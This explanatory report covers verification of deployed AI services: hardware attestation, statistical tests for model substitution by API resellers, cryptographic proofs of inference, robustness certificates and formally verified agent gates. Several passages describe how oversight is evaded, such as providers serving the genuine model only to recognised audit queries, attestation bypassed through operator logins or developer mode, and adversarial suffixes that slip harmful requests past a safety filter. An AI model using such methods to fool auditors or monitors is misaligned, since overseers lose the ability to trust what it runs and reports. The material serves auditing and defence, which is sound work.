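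Sol pbc, which makes a journaling app, uses a simpler arrangement. Before sending anything, the app checks the company's server against expected values in the app's open-source code. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) explains that the company can't change what the app accepts without visibly releasing a new version to everyone.

Public code helps only if people read it. Miller reports that several attested AI services share a software stack that has had only one professional security audit, which covered one component in 2025. Volunteers do most of the other reviewing. *Is private inference real yet?*, a set of independent ratings, describes a service whose measured software, in May 2026, let the operator log in to the machine. The login was part of the software being measured, so the measurement still matched, and no check by the customer could have closed this gap.

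### Who has the machine

Researchers with physical access to servers have extracted attestation keys from machines with Intel and AMD processors, according to SC Media. Both companies consider physical attacks outside what their trusted execution environments (TEEs) protect against, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) restates that position.

The chip makers' position matters because the operator is often the party under suspicion. An AI company that owns its data centre has physical access to every server in it. If it rents servers from a cloud provider, it would need the provider's help or negligence to gain that access. An attestation is therefore stronger evidence when the operator rents its machines than when it owns them. With AWS Nitro Enclaves, AWS both designs the hardware and runs the data centre, so customers have to trust it for both. Removing the need to trust the chip maker would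 require a different kind of evidence, such as a zero-knowledge proof, which still takes far too much computation for routine use with large models.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several makers, so that each reader can rely on whichever one they trust. But the weights and test questions would then be in several places, and a break in any one TEE could expose them.

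Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reaches a similar conclusion about a wider set of twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling AI systems in use. Fifteen are based on technology already in commercial production, but Ansari finds that they are ready only if the operator cooperates. Ansari rates none of the twenty adequate against an operator with the resources of a state.

### Services that offered attestation in late 2026

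By the end of 2026, users could check attestations from several AI services, most of them small. Sol pbc's app sends no text to the company's rented server until signed evidence from an AMD processor, a virtual TPM and an NVIDIA GPU passes its checks. Phala's *Private Inference* describes a signed receipt for every response, which the customer can check against a fresh attestation. OpenGradient's *Private LLM Inference* describes a service in which prompts are encrypted to an attested enclave and a relay hides who sent them. Chutes also runs models on attested hardware, and Agar says in *Private AI inference* that some workloads can add end-to-end encryption.

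Among larger companies, Apple uses attested servers for the parts of Apple Intelligence that are too demanding for a phone. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* also lists Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests about WhatsApp messages. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) argue in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* that TEEs don't resolve the conflict between AI features and private messaging. In September 2026, the Canadian company Cohere added confidential computing to its Model Vault service for businesses. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere plans to publish the full serving software so that auditors can confirm that it doesn't log or leak data.

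OpenAI began testing its own version, Private Inference, with a small group of business customers in November 2026. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had not set a date for general release. Anthropic has published a design in its *Confidential Inference Paper*, but *OpenPcc* notes that the paper did not include an implementation others could deploy.

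A service can offer attestation and still process some requests without its protection. Attackers breached a Phala server in November 2026, and Miller reports that the server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the trusted execution environment (TEE). Customers can avoid this only if their software checks the attestation each time and stops when the check fails, as Sol pbc's app does.

Most of these services sell privacy, and they use attestation to show that the operator can't read or keep customers' prompts. This privacy may leave less evidence for anyone who later disputes what the system did. Under the arrangement in OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*, for example, an automated system checks requests for misuse, and OpenAI sees only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer shares more. A hospital using such a service would have to keep its own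 copies of the prompts, replies and attestations to show later which software gave a particular answer.

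## Can outsiders tell which model is answering?

An audit report or benchmark score applies only to the model examined. A hospital might choose a chatbot because its model did well on a medical test, but the service may be running a cheaper model to which the score doesn't apply. Model substitution means serving a different model from the one named, for some or all requests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that companies may do this to save money, since large models are expensive to run, or to shift requests to a less busy model when demand is high.

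An attestation can identify the model if the provider offers one, but most customers can only send prompts and read the answers. With enough answers and a trustworthy source to compare them with, they can usually tell when a service has replaced the model entirely. Partial replacement, or replacement with a closely related model, is much harder to detect.

### Why one answer is not enough

The simplest check, asking the model what it is, is unreliable because models often answer incorrectly. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that a DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations. Providers can also instruct a model to give any name they choose.

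To tell which model a service is running, an auditor has to compare how often each answer comes up in the service and in a genuine copy, rather than compare single answers. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services that ran two open models, with random sampling switched off. The answers never exactly matched those from their own copies, probably because of differences in rounding and serving software.

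### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treat this question as a two-sample test in *Model Equality Testing*. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the model, then tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same source. The false-alarm rate is how often the test flags a service that runs the right model. The detection rate, or statistical power, is how often the test flags a service that runs a different model.

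Suppose the prompt asks for a coin flip. The reference copy answers "heads" 90% of the time and the service 50%. Two reference answers then agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two answers from the service with probability 0.5, and one of each with probability 0.5. The test measures the distance between the two sources as

0.82 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32.

If the frequencies were the same, the distance would be zero. For longer answers, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same token or character, instead of checking whether the answers match exactly. To test whether a distance could be due to chance, the auditor can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups many times, and count how often the random groups are at least as far apart as the original two.

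A test with 25 prompts, about 10 answers to each, and a false-alarm rate of 5% had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models with lower-precision weights or hidden watermarks in their text. It detected every swap between different models, except some within the Llama family, where the rate was around 75%.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one provider) that served Meta's open Llama models. Eleven gave different answers from Meta's published weights. The test had a false-alarm rate of 1%, so chance should account for less than one of these. Each audit cost under a dollar. Some endpoints differed more from Meta's weights than an entirely different model would have, but the test can't show why.

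### Ranking one answer among a hundred

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends each prompt only once, because a provider might notice someone sending the same prompt ten times. The auditor generates 100 more answers to the prompt with a genuine copy of the model, then scores these and the provider's answer by how unexpected their words are to the genuine model. Each answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks in the genuine model's ranking of possible next tokens.

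An auditor can score a service's answer to a prompt and rank it among answers from the genuine model. If the service runs that model, its answer is equally likely to land at any rank. Its ranks over 100 prompts should therefore be evenly spread, which a standard statistical test can check. The auditor needs the model's weights to compute the scores, so the method works only for open models.

Zhu and colleagues averaged the detection rate over shares of substituted requests ranging from none to all. For three models compressed to 4 bits per weight, the average was between 0.39 and 0.64, higher than for the two-sample test. Compression to 8 bits was almost undetectable, with averages between 0.05 and 0.13. Hidden prompts designed to switch off a model's safety training were much easier to detect, with averages of 0.86 or more.

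The rank test was also less sensitive to formatting than the two-sample test. One provider left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. The two-sample test flagged this provider every time, but only 21% of the time after Zhu and colleagues put the space back.

### Allowing for honest settings

A provider can run the right weights and still fail both tests because it has changed other settings. It might allow more randomness in the choice of words, penalise repetition or add default instructions. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to separate such changes from partial substitution. They reason that changing a setting shifts all the answers together, while a substitute model adds a few answers that remain odd whatever the settings.

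The auditor runs the genuine model over each answer and computes

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

Here sₜ is how surprising token t is to the genuine model (the negative logarithm of its probability), Hₜ is the average surprise at that point under the model, and σₜ² is the variance of that surprise. A score of 3 means the whole answer is three standard deviations more surprising than a typical one. The auditor then adjusts the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, until the scores balance around zero, and counts the answers that still score above 3. The service fails the test if the count exceeds a threshold. The auditor sets this threshold by simulating 16 to 19 plausible honest configurations and using the one that produces the most answers with scores above 3.

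An API-TAIL audit takes 200 requests, less than $0.16 in charges and two to eight minutes on a GPU, but it also needs the model's weights. Mei and colleagues tried it on 26 endpoints that they judged honest from the providers' documentation and a short test. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each. When 10% of the answers came from another model, API-TAIL detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and request type. After Mei and colleagues adjusted the two older tests to tolerate the same honest settings, neither could detect 10% substitution in the main comparisons, which used short answers.

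The method depends on the auditor thinking of the right settings. When Mei and colleagues left settings such as repetition penalties out of the simulations, the test flagged the model developer's own service in 27% of audits with short answers.

### Comparing choices of tool

Some services for agents return only a tool call, not text. For these, *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares which tools the models choose. A task might be to send an email, with equivalent tools for Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. The auditor gives 20 such tasks, 50 times each, to both the service and a reference model, then computes the distance between their choices as in the coin example. The 1,000 queries to the service usually cost less than a dollar.

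AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open models and raised no false alarms when it compared each model with itself. It was also less sensitive to hidden instructions than two text-based tests. Wang and colleagues gave five small models three different system prompts each and changed nothing else. AgentProv raised false alarms in 1 of the 15 cases (7%), compared with 10 (67%) for the two-sample test and 8 (53%) for the rank test. With so few cases, however, AgentProv's true false-alarm rate could easily be as high as 20%. Even adding a system prompt that contained only a space made some models fail the text-based tests.

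These are false alarms if the customer only wants to verify the model's identity, since the weights were the same. But an auditor who wants to detect changes like the one to Grok's prompt might prefer a test that is sensitive to them.

For closed models, the reference has to come from the developer's own API, so an auditor can check a reseller but not the developer. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, using questions at the edge of what a model knows. The test caught all 155 substitutions tried and flagged none of 16 genuine endpoints, though a test with a true false-alarm rate of 10% could also flag none of 16.

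### When only some requests go elsewhere

Suppose a service sends 5% of requests, chosen at random, to another model, and the auditor can tell perfectly which model wrote each answer. The chance that 50 queries all reach the genuine model is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The auditor needs 59 queries to bring that chance below 5%. If the service diverts only 1% of requests, the auditor needs 299 queries for the same result.

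Real tests of single answers are far from perfect. Suppose a service uses a substitute model for 5% of its answers, and a test flags half of the substitute's answers and 1% of genuine ones. The test will flag 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 50% = 3.45% of this service's answers, compared with 1% for an honest service. With 50 queries, the auditor has to tolerate two flagged answers to keep the false-alarm rate below 5%, and will catch the service only about 25% of the time. With 200 queries, the auditor has to tolerate five, and the detection rate rises to about 69%.

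*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) uses similar calculations in an audit called IRIS. The auditor asks for random numbers, because each model has its own biases when picking them. The auditor first measures how often the test flags the genuine model and each likely substitute, then calculates how many queries are needed. Halving the share of requests diverted to a substitute roughly doubles that number. For pairs of models that the test could separate well enough, IRIS detected the diversion of 30% of requests 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. For substitutes the auditor had already measured, it also estimated the diverted share to within about 4 percentage points.

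Detection also depends heavily on which model answers the requests. The table shows how often API-TAIL detected various substitutes for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, using 200 requests with each provider's default settings.

| Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
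| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows show the same model on different hosts, so how each host ran it must have affected the result. AgentProv is also poor at detecting partial substitution. It did not detect the switch when GPT-5.4-mini answered 60% of the requests meant for GPT-5.4.

All these calculations assume that the service chooses at random which requests to send to another model. If it substitutes only at busy times, or only for certain customers, an auditor who tests at a quiet time or from a different account may find nothing, however many queries they send.

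### Seventeen resellers and 187 papers

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to leading models, including in countries where the developers don't sell it, without documenting where the answers come from. The study found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. If a reseller used a different model from the one it advertised, a paper's results would describe the wrong model.

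Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three resellers, or 24 endpoints. They used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

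In a trial with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. At that 3% rate, fewer than one of the 11 failures would be a false alarm on average. Hidden prompts might raise the false-alarm rate. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, they caused an adapted version of LLMmap to wrongly reject 3 of 15 cases. Even at that 20% rate, only about five of 24 honest endpoints would fail, fewer than the 11 failures found.

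Individual matches are less certain. The two endpoints that resembled GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition, a much smaller gap than expected for a model of that size. They may have been running a different substitute, or no substitute at all. One endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini matched the larger GPT-5, which is hard to explain as a way to save money.

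The largest drop in accuracy came from a model that passed the fingerprint check. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's API and about 37% through the three resellers, yet LLMmap identified it as Gemini-2.5-flash at all three. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have run the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off.

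This is why Zhang and colleagues treat differences in behaviour, evidence of substitution and intent separately. A lower score shows that an endpoint behaves differently from the official one. They report evidence of substitution only when the fingerprint matches a specific other model, and they say that even this does not prove which model is running. They draw no conclusions about intent. For example, a supplier could have misled the reseller.

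### Why an honest service can fail

People disagree about whether a compressed model is still the same model. Gao and colleagues count undisclosed compression as a deviation from the published weights, while Mei and colleagues include some compressed versions among their honest configurations. A customer who cares about compression should have the contract specify the model's numerical precision, though compliance may be difficult to check. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from that of their 8-bit versions, and the classifiers did no better than chance.

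Hardware can also affect the result. When Zhu and colleagues compared identical models on two kinds of GPU, the two-sample test flagged a difference in 8% to 14% of trials and the rank test in 6% to 9%, although they had set both tests to a 5% false-alarm rate.

Long conversations make tests of a model's identity less accurate. When asked for a random digit, one Gemma model chose 3 in 94% of cases at the start of a conversation, but 7 in 77% of cases later in long conversations. Tian compared nine models' answers in long conversations with the same models' answers in new ones, and a standard two-sample test wrongly flagged each model as different in at least 55% of trials. The conversation history can also hide a real substitution, because a model that takes over tends to imitate the style of the earlier replies.

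Tian's method sends the same conversation to the official model several times and ranks the service's reply among the official replies. In tests on two closed models, it had a false-alarm rate of 5.6% and detected 81% of substitutions after four replies. The method took 16 calls to the official model, which cost about $0.45 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

### How long a result lasts

A service that passes a test may be running the right model, or the auditor may have sent too few queries to notice the wrong one. Even a correct result covers only the period of the test, because a provider can switch models an hour later. The market for shadow APIs is especially unstable, and 4 of the 17 services had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished their paper. They recommend repeating a small set of checks every day or every few thousand requests.

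Repeated tests produce more false alarms. If a test has a 5% false-alarm rate and is run every month, an honest provider has a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). An auditor who tests regularly therefore needs a stricter threshold, or a second test to confirm each failure. They also need fresh reference answers, because an honest reseller could fail if the developer has updated the official model since the auditor collected the old ones.

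These tests all depend on the provider treating the auditor's queries like anyone else's. A provider that can recognise test queries can answer them with the genuine model and use a cheaper one for everything else. Auditors can make their queries harder to recognise by using prompts that look like ordinary requests, keeping them private and replacing them often, but they can't rule out this kind of switching from the answers alone. To get stronger evidence, they need the provider to cooperate by supplying hardware attestation, a cryptographic proof of the computation, or access that lets someone else recompute a sample of the answers.

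## What can a mathematical proof guarantee about an AI system?

A provider that cooperates can offer customers a mathematical proof about its system, and not only answers to compare. The word "proof" covers three techniques that establish quite different things:

- A proof of computation shows that a particular set of weights produced a particular reply.
- A robustness certificate shows that a classifier gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of a given one.
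- Formal verification shows that a piece of ordinary software, such as the program that carries out an agent's tool calls, follows a stated rule on every input.

### Checking a calculation without repeating it

For a proof of computation, the provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, such as the root of a Merkle tree built over them. It then sends a proof with each reply. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim to be proved as

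y = F(W, x, r),

where y is the reply, W the committed weights, x the prompt, r the seed for any random choices, and F the exact procedure for running the model. The customer checks the proof against the commitment and never needs the weights. Unlike a hardware attestation, the result doesn't depend on trusting a chip maker.

Checking is much cheaper than running the model because a random test can replace a full recalculation. Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose a server multiplies A = (1 2; 3 4) by B = (2 0; 1 5), where semicolons separate the rows, and reports C = (4 10; 10 21). The last entry should be 20. The customer picks a random vector v, say (3, 2), and computes

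A(Bv) = (32, 70) and Cv = (32, 72).

The mismatch exposes the error. The customer would have missed it only if the second number in v had been zero, which has a one in two billion chance if the customer draws the numbers from two billion possible values. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, this check takes 75 million multiplications instead of the 125 billion needed for the full product.

The server must commit to C before it learns v, because otherwise it could choose errors that would pass the test. Proof systems therefore make the server commit to the intermediate results first, then derive the random numbers from a hash of those commitments. Related tests cover the other steps of the model, and the last one compares the result with the committed weights. Solberg puts the chance that a false claim survives a round of the tests at 2⁻¹⁰³, or about one in 10³¹.

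Each of these tests reveals a little about the weights. In a zero-knowledge proof, the provider masks the revealed values with random numbers, so that someone without the weights could have generated messages that look the same. The customer therefore learns nothing except that the claim is true. Solberg's system omits this step to save work, so a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. The system suits open models, whose weights are already public.

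### From thousands of times the work to tens

In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* estimated that zero-knowledge checking takes thousands of times as much computation as running the model. A month later, *NanoZK* still had to extrapolate from smaller tests to estimate the proving time for a model the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

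By November, two systems, Solberg's and FlashProve, had reduced the computation needed for a proof to less than a hundred times that of running the model, and they worked on much larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve as a way for providers to commit to a model and then prove that it produced each response. The table compares both systems with zkLLM, a 2024 system, using figures from Solberg, Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

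| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one inference | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion weights, about 17 billion used per token) | About 110 tokens per second | 18.8 MB | 17 to 21 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 19 seconds | No |

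FlashProve and Sable each need only one GPU. Pogorelec reports that FlashProve's overhead per GPU, compared with standard serving software, was about 72 times across runs and 94 times at the heaviest load. Solberg reports an overhead of 41 to 50 times for Sable, but measured it against Solberg's own serving program, so the figures don't show which system is more efficient. A Sable proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents in GPU time. That is too much to spend on every message in a free chatbot, but a provider could afford to prove a random sample of replies or a reply that a customer disputes.

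### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right result, but ordinary serving software rounds slightly differently from one machine or batch to the next. Both systems therefore replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B picked a different most probable token from the original at 13.7% of positions in a test text. FlashProve's version did so at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text. For two other models, Solberg's versions still scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. As with a compressed model, a customer who relies on an audit of the original needs evidence that the replacement behaves like it.

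Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to avoid the replacement by proving replies produced by unmodified serving software, including its random sampling. The main demonstration took 450 seconds of GPU time for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with well under a billion weights. Song has not yet finished the proof that this version of the system does not reveal secret information.

Customers also need to know which part of a reply the proof covers. By default, Solberg notes, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the most probable one after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but more loosely. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and if someone cuts a reply short, what remains still passes as a complete reply. Sable covers the whole reply, including where it stops, and derives the random seed partly from a number the customer supplies. A provider that controlled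 the seed could rerun a question until the model recommended the provider's own product.

Even a proof of the whole reply shows only that the committed weights produced it from the given prompt. If a hospital's chatbot recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug, the proof will still verify if those weights and that prompt produce that answer. It will also verify if someone has put a harmful instruction in the hidden part of the prompt, as long as the computation used that prompt. For an agent, the proof covers the text of a tool call but not what the harness did with it.

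The proof software can have faults too. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, to show that their protocol is sound and hides the weights, but Pogorelec reports that they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. The developers also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test proof. Nobody has formally verified FlashProve's prover. A faulty prover can't make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak the weights. Gunton describes a similar problem with SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that programs ran correctly. Its developers had parts of it formally verified, and reviewers later found gaps that nobody had listed among the known limitations.

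### Recomputing a sample

It takes less computation to record the calculation as it runs and recheck small parts of it later. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called AFTune that does this. A model processes text in a series of layers, which AFTune divides into blocks. It saves the numbers that pass from one block to the next and sends hashes of them to the customer. The customer later picks a block at random. A trusted execution environment (TEE) on the provider's side loads that block's weights and saved input, recomputes the output, and compares it with the saved output. The weights stay hidden from the customer, and the TEE doesn't have to hold the whole model.

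The number of checks the customer needs depends on how the provider cheats. Suppose the model has 16 blocks. A provider that skips half of them to save money fails each random check with probability ½, so five checks will catch it 97% of the time. A provider that only wants to influence the answers could alter a single block. Each check then catches it with probability 1/16, so the customer needs 47 checks, each on a different altered reply, for a 95% chance of catching it. The comparison also has to tolerate rounding differences, so very small changes can go undetected.

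*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes an even lighter check. The provider commits to all the intermediate values, which took 5.8 milliseconds for Llama-2-7B, and then reveals only those along one path through the network, which the customer can check in about 12 milliseconds. But each proof is 3.4 MB and includes the weights along the path, so it reveals a small part of the model.

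A verifier that has its own copy of the model may be able to use fingerprints instead of a cryptographic proof. *TOPLOC* describes a method that records a compact summary of the model's internal values as it generates text, which the verifier can check with a fraction of the original computation. In its developers' tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. Solberg points out that this check is approximate and statistical, whereas a cryptographic proof is exact and doesn't require the verifier to have the weights.

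### The same answer within a small distance

An image classifier can change its answer after an alteration too slight for a person to notice. A robustness certificate guarantees that no alteration to a particular input, up to a stated size, will do this. Randomised smoothing is a common way to produce such certificates for large networks, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved an exact guarantee for it in 2019.

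The operator makes many copies of the image and adds random noise to every pixel value, with standard deviation σ. The classifier labels each noisy copy, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common label. Write p_A for the probability of the most common label and p_B for that of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every image within the distance

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

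Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is about −2.33, so R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The formula comes from considering the worst case. Moving the image by a distance d can't reduce the top label's probability below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), or raise the runner-up's above Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ). The two bounds are equal when d = R. In the example, both are 50% at that distance, and beyond it the runner-up might win.

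A radius of 1.16 is small. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, each of which runs from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an attacker who changed them all equally could change each by only 0.003, less than one of the 255 steps of brightness on an ordinary screen. Rotating the image slightly would usually produce a distance much larger than 1.16.

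The operator also has to estimate p_A from a sample. To be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.99, the operator needs 688 noisy copies that all receive the same label. The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, which has to label hundreds of copies for each answer. If the operator deploys the original classifier because it is faster, the guarantee does not apply to the system its customers use.

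A constant answer can still be wrong. If the smoothed classifier labels a scan of a tumour "benign" with p_A = 0.99, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every scan within a distance of 1.16 from the original. A classifier that labels everything "benign" is perfectly robust, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. Cohen and colleagues achieved a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

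Text needs a different measure of distance, such as the number of added or changed words. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) considers attackers who add a string of meaningless tokens to the end of a harmful request to get it past a filter. The method runs the filter on the full prompt and on versions with the last 1 to 20 tokens removed. If the added string has at most 20 tokens, one of these versions is the original request, so the method catches the attack whenever the filter catches the original request. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, these 21 runs cover more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings. With Llama 2 as the filter, the guarantee held for 92% of the harmful requests tested.

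This guarantee covers only the filter's verdict, not what the model would write. An attacker can also get around it by rewording the request. Requiring the same answer after any small edit isn't always desirable, because removing "not" from an instruction can reverse its meaning.

### Proofs about ordinary software

A deployed system also contains ordinary programs that read files, check permissions and carry out tool calls. Developers can formally verify these programs by writing a precise statement of what each one must do, called the specification, and constructing a proof that the program meets it. A small program, the proof checker, then verifies every step of the proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing such proofs is a good task for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

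Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest test of this idea so far. Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program random inputs to see if it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the project automatically turned these tests into specifications, and that Claude then wrote the proofs. A compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

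According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover only 239 test programs and inputs smaller than 64 MB. They show that each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. They don't cover functions that the test programs never call. A library that reads contracts could meet all these conditions and still return the wrong payment date. To exclude such errors, the specification has to describe the right output. OpenNET reports one proof of this stronger kind, which shows that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard for that compression format.

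The proofs also apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, but many servers use x86 processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published proof of how a complete x86 program of a common type behaves under Linux. When a proof is about the compiled program, nobody has to trust the compiler.

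Other projects prove something about a simplified description of the code, which is easier but gives a weaker guarantee. In one case described in *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), the head of Claude Code had Claude Opus 5.5 write a Lean description of Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't yet establish that the code is correct, because the description may differ from the code.

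### A gate that works with any model

A developer can prove properties of a small program, or gate, that all an agent's emails must pass through, although nobody can yet prove that a large language model will never try to send a contract to a newspaper. For the law firm's agent, the gate reads each tool call and sends the email only if a grant covers its recipient and attachment.

Let Sₜ be the set of emails that the gate has sent after t tool calls, and Gₜ the set of emails covered by grants issued up to then. The rule is that Sₜ is always contained in Gₜ. It holds at the start, when the gate has sent nothing. At each later step, the gate receives text from the model and either sends nothing or sends one email that it has just found in Gₜ. Since grants stay on record, the rule still holds after that step, and therefore after any number of steps.

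This proof assumes nothing about the text the model sends, so it holds whether that text results from a mistake, an instruction hidden in a document, or a deliberate attempt by the model to get around the rule. It also remains valid if the firm replaces the model, provided that the gate stays the same.

The firm still has to establish that the gate covered by the proof is the one in use, that the agent has no other way to send email, and that the list of grants is correct. The rule itself may be incomplete. A gate that never sends anything would satisfy it, so the firm also needs a rule requiring that authorised emails go out. And a permitted email with the right attachment can still contain a false statement.

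### Untested inputs and undefined harms

The main advantage of proofs is that they cover inputs nobody has tested. An eight-byte input has 2⁶⁴ possible values, and a computer testing a billion a second would need about 585 years to try them all. This matters because attackers look for the cases that testers missed. A gate proved to block any outgoing text containing the digits of the owner's social security number would have prevented the leak in Shapira and colleagues' experiment, however the stranger phrased the request.

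The same gate would let the number through if the agent spelled it out in words. The proof would still be valid, because the specification covered only digits. Such errors are easy to miss. Succinct, which develops cryptographic proof systems, describes in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* how a mistake in its definitions weakened a theorem, and says it found most such problems only after building a tool for reviewing them. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) warns that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things, and that systems with this label can still have bugs.

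For a social security number, the developer can add spelled-out digits to the rule. Deception is a much harder case because it has no agreed formal definition. Whether a statement deceives depends on what the speaker knows and what the listener will conclude from it. An agent that tells a customer "we have received no complaints about this product" may be telling the literal truth if the complaints page has been broken for a month. A rule against false statements would allow that sentence, but banning every statement that might mislead someone would block a lot of honest advice.

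Without a formal definition of deception, developers can train a classifier to label messages as deceptive or honest, then prove that the system sends only messages labeled honest. But this proof doesn't show that the labels are correct, so the system will still send a deceptive message if the classifier labels it honest.

A narrower rule can still prevent some forms of deception. A bank could require every interest rate in its agent's replies to match the current entry in its database, and prove that its software blocks any reply that breaks this rule. Customers would then never receive an invented rate, though the agent could still mention only the loans that earn the bank the most.

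## What does passing an audit say about behaviour after deployment?

A mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried, but only for behaviour that someone has defined precisely. For most of what people want from an AI system, such as sound advice or honest answers, an auditor has to test a sample of cases and generalise. A system that passes every test can still fail many times in a large service, and may fail more often if the test differs from real use.

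### Three thousand clean tests

Suppose an auditor gives a bank's customer service chatbot n requests, chosen at random from the kind its customers send, and finds no failures. Let p be the chance that the chatbot fails on a random request. If the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

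(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If an auditor runs n independent trials and sees no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 3,000 clean trials, the bound is one failure per thousand requests. If a chatbot handles ten million requests a day, the audit is compatible with 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, but these trials alone can't show that. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the auditor would need 30 million clean trials.

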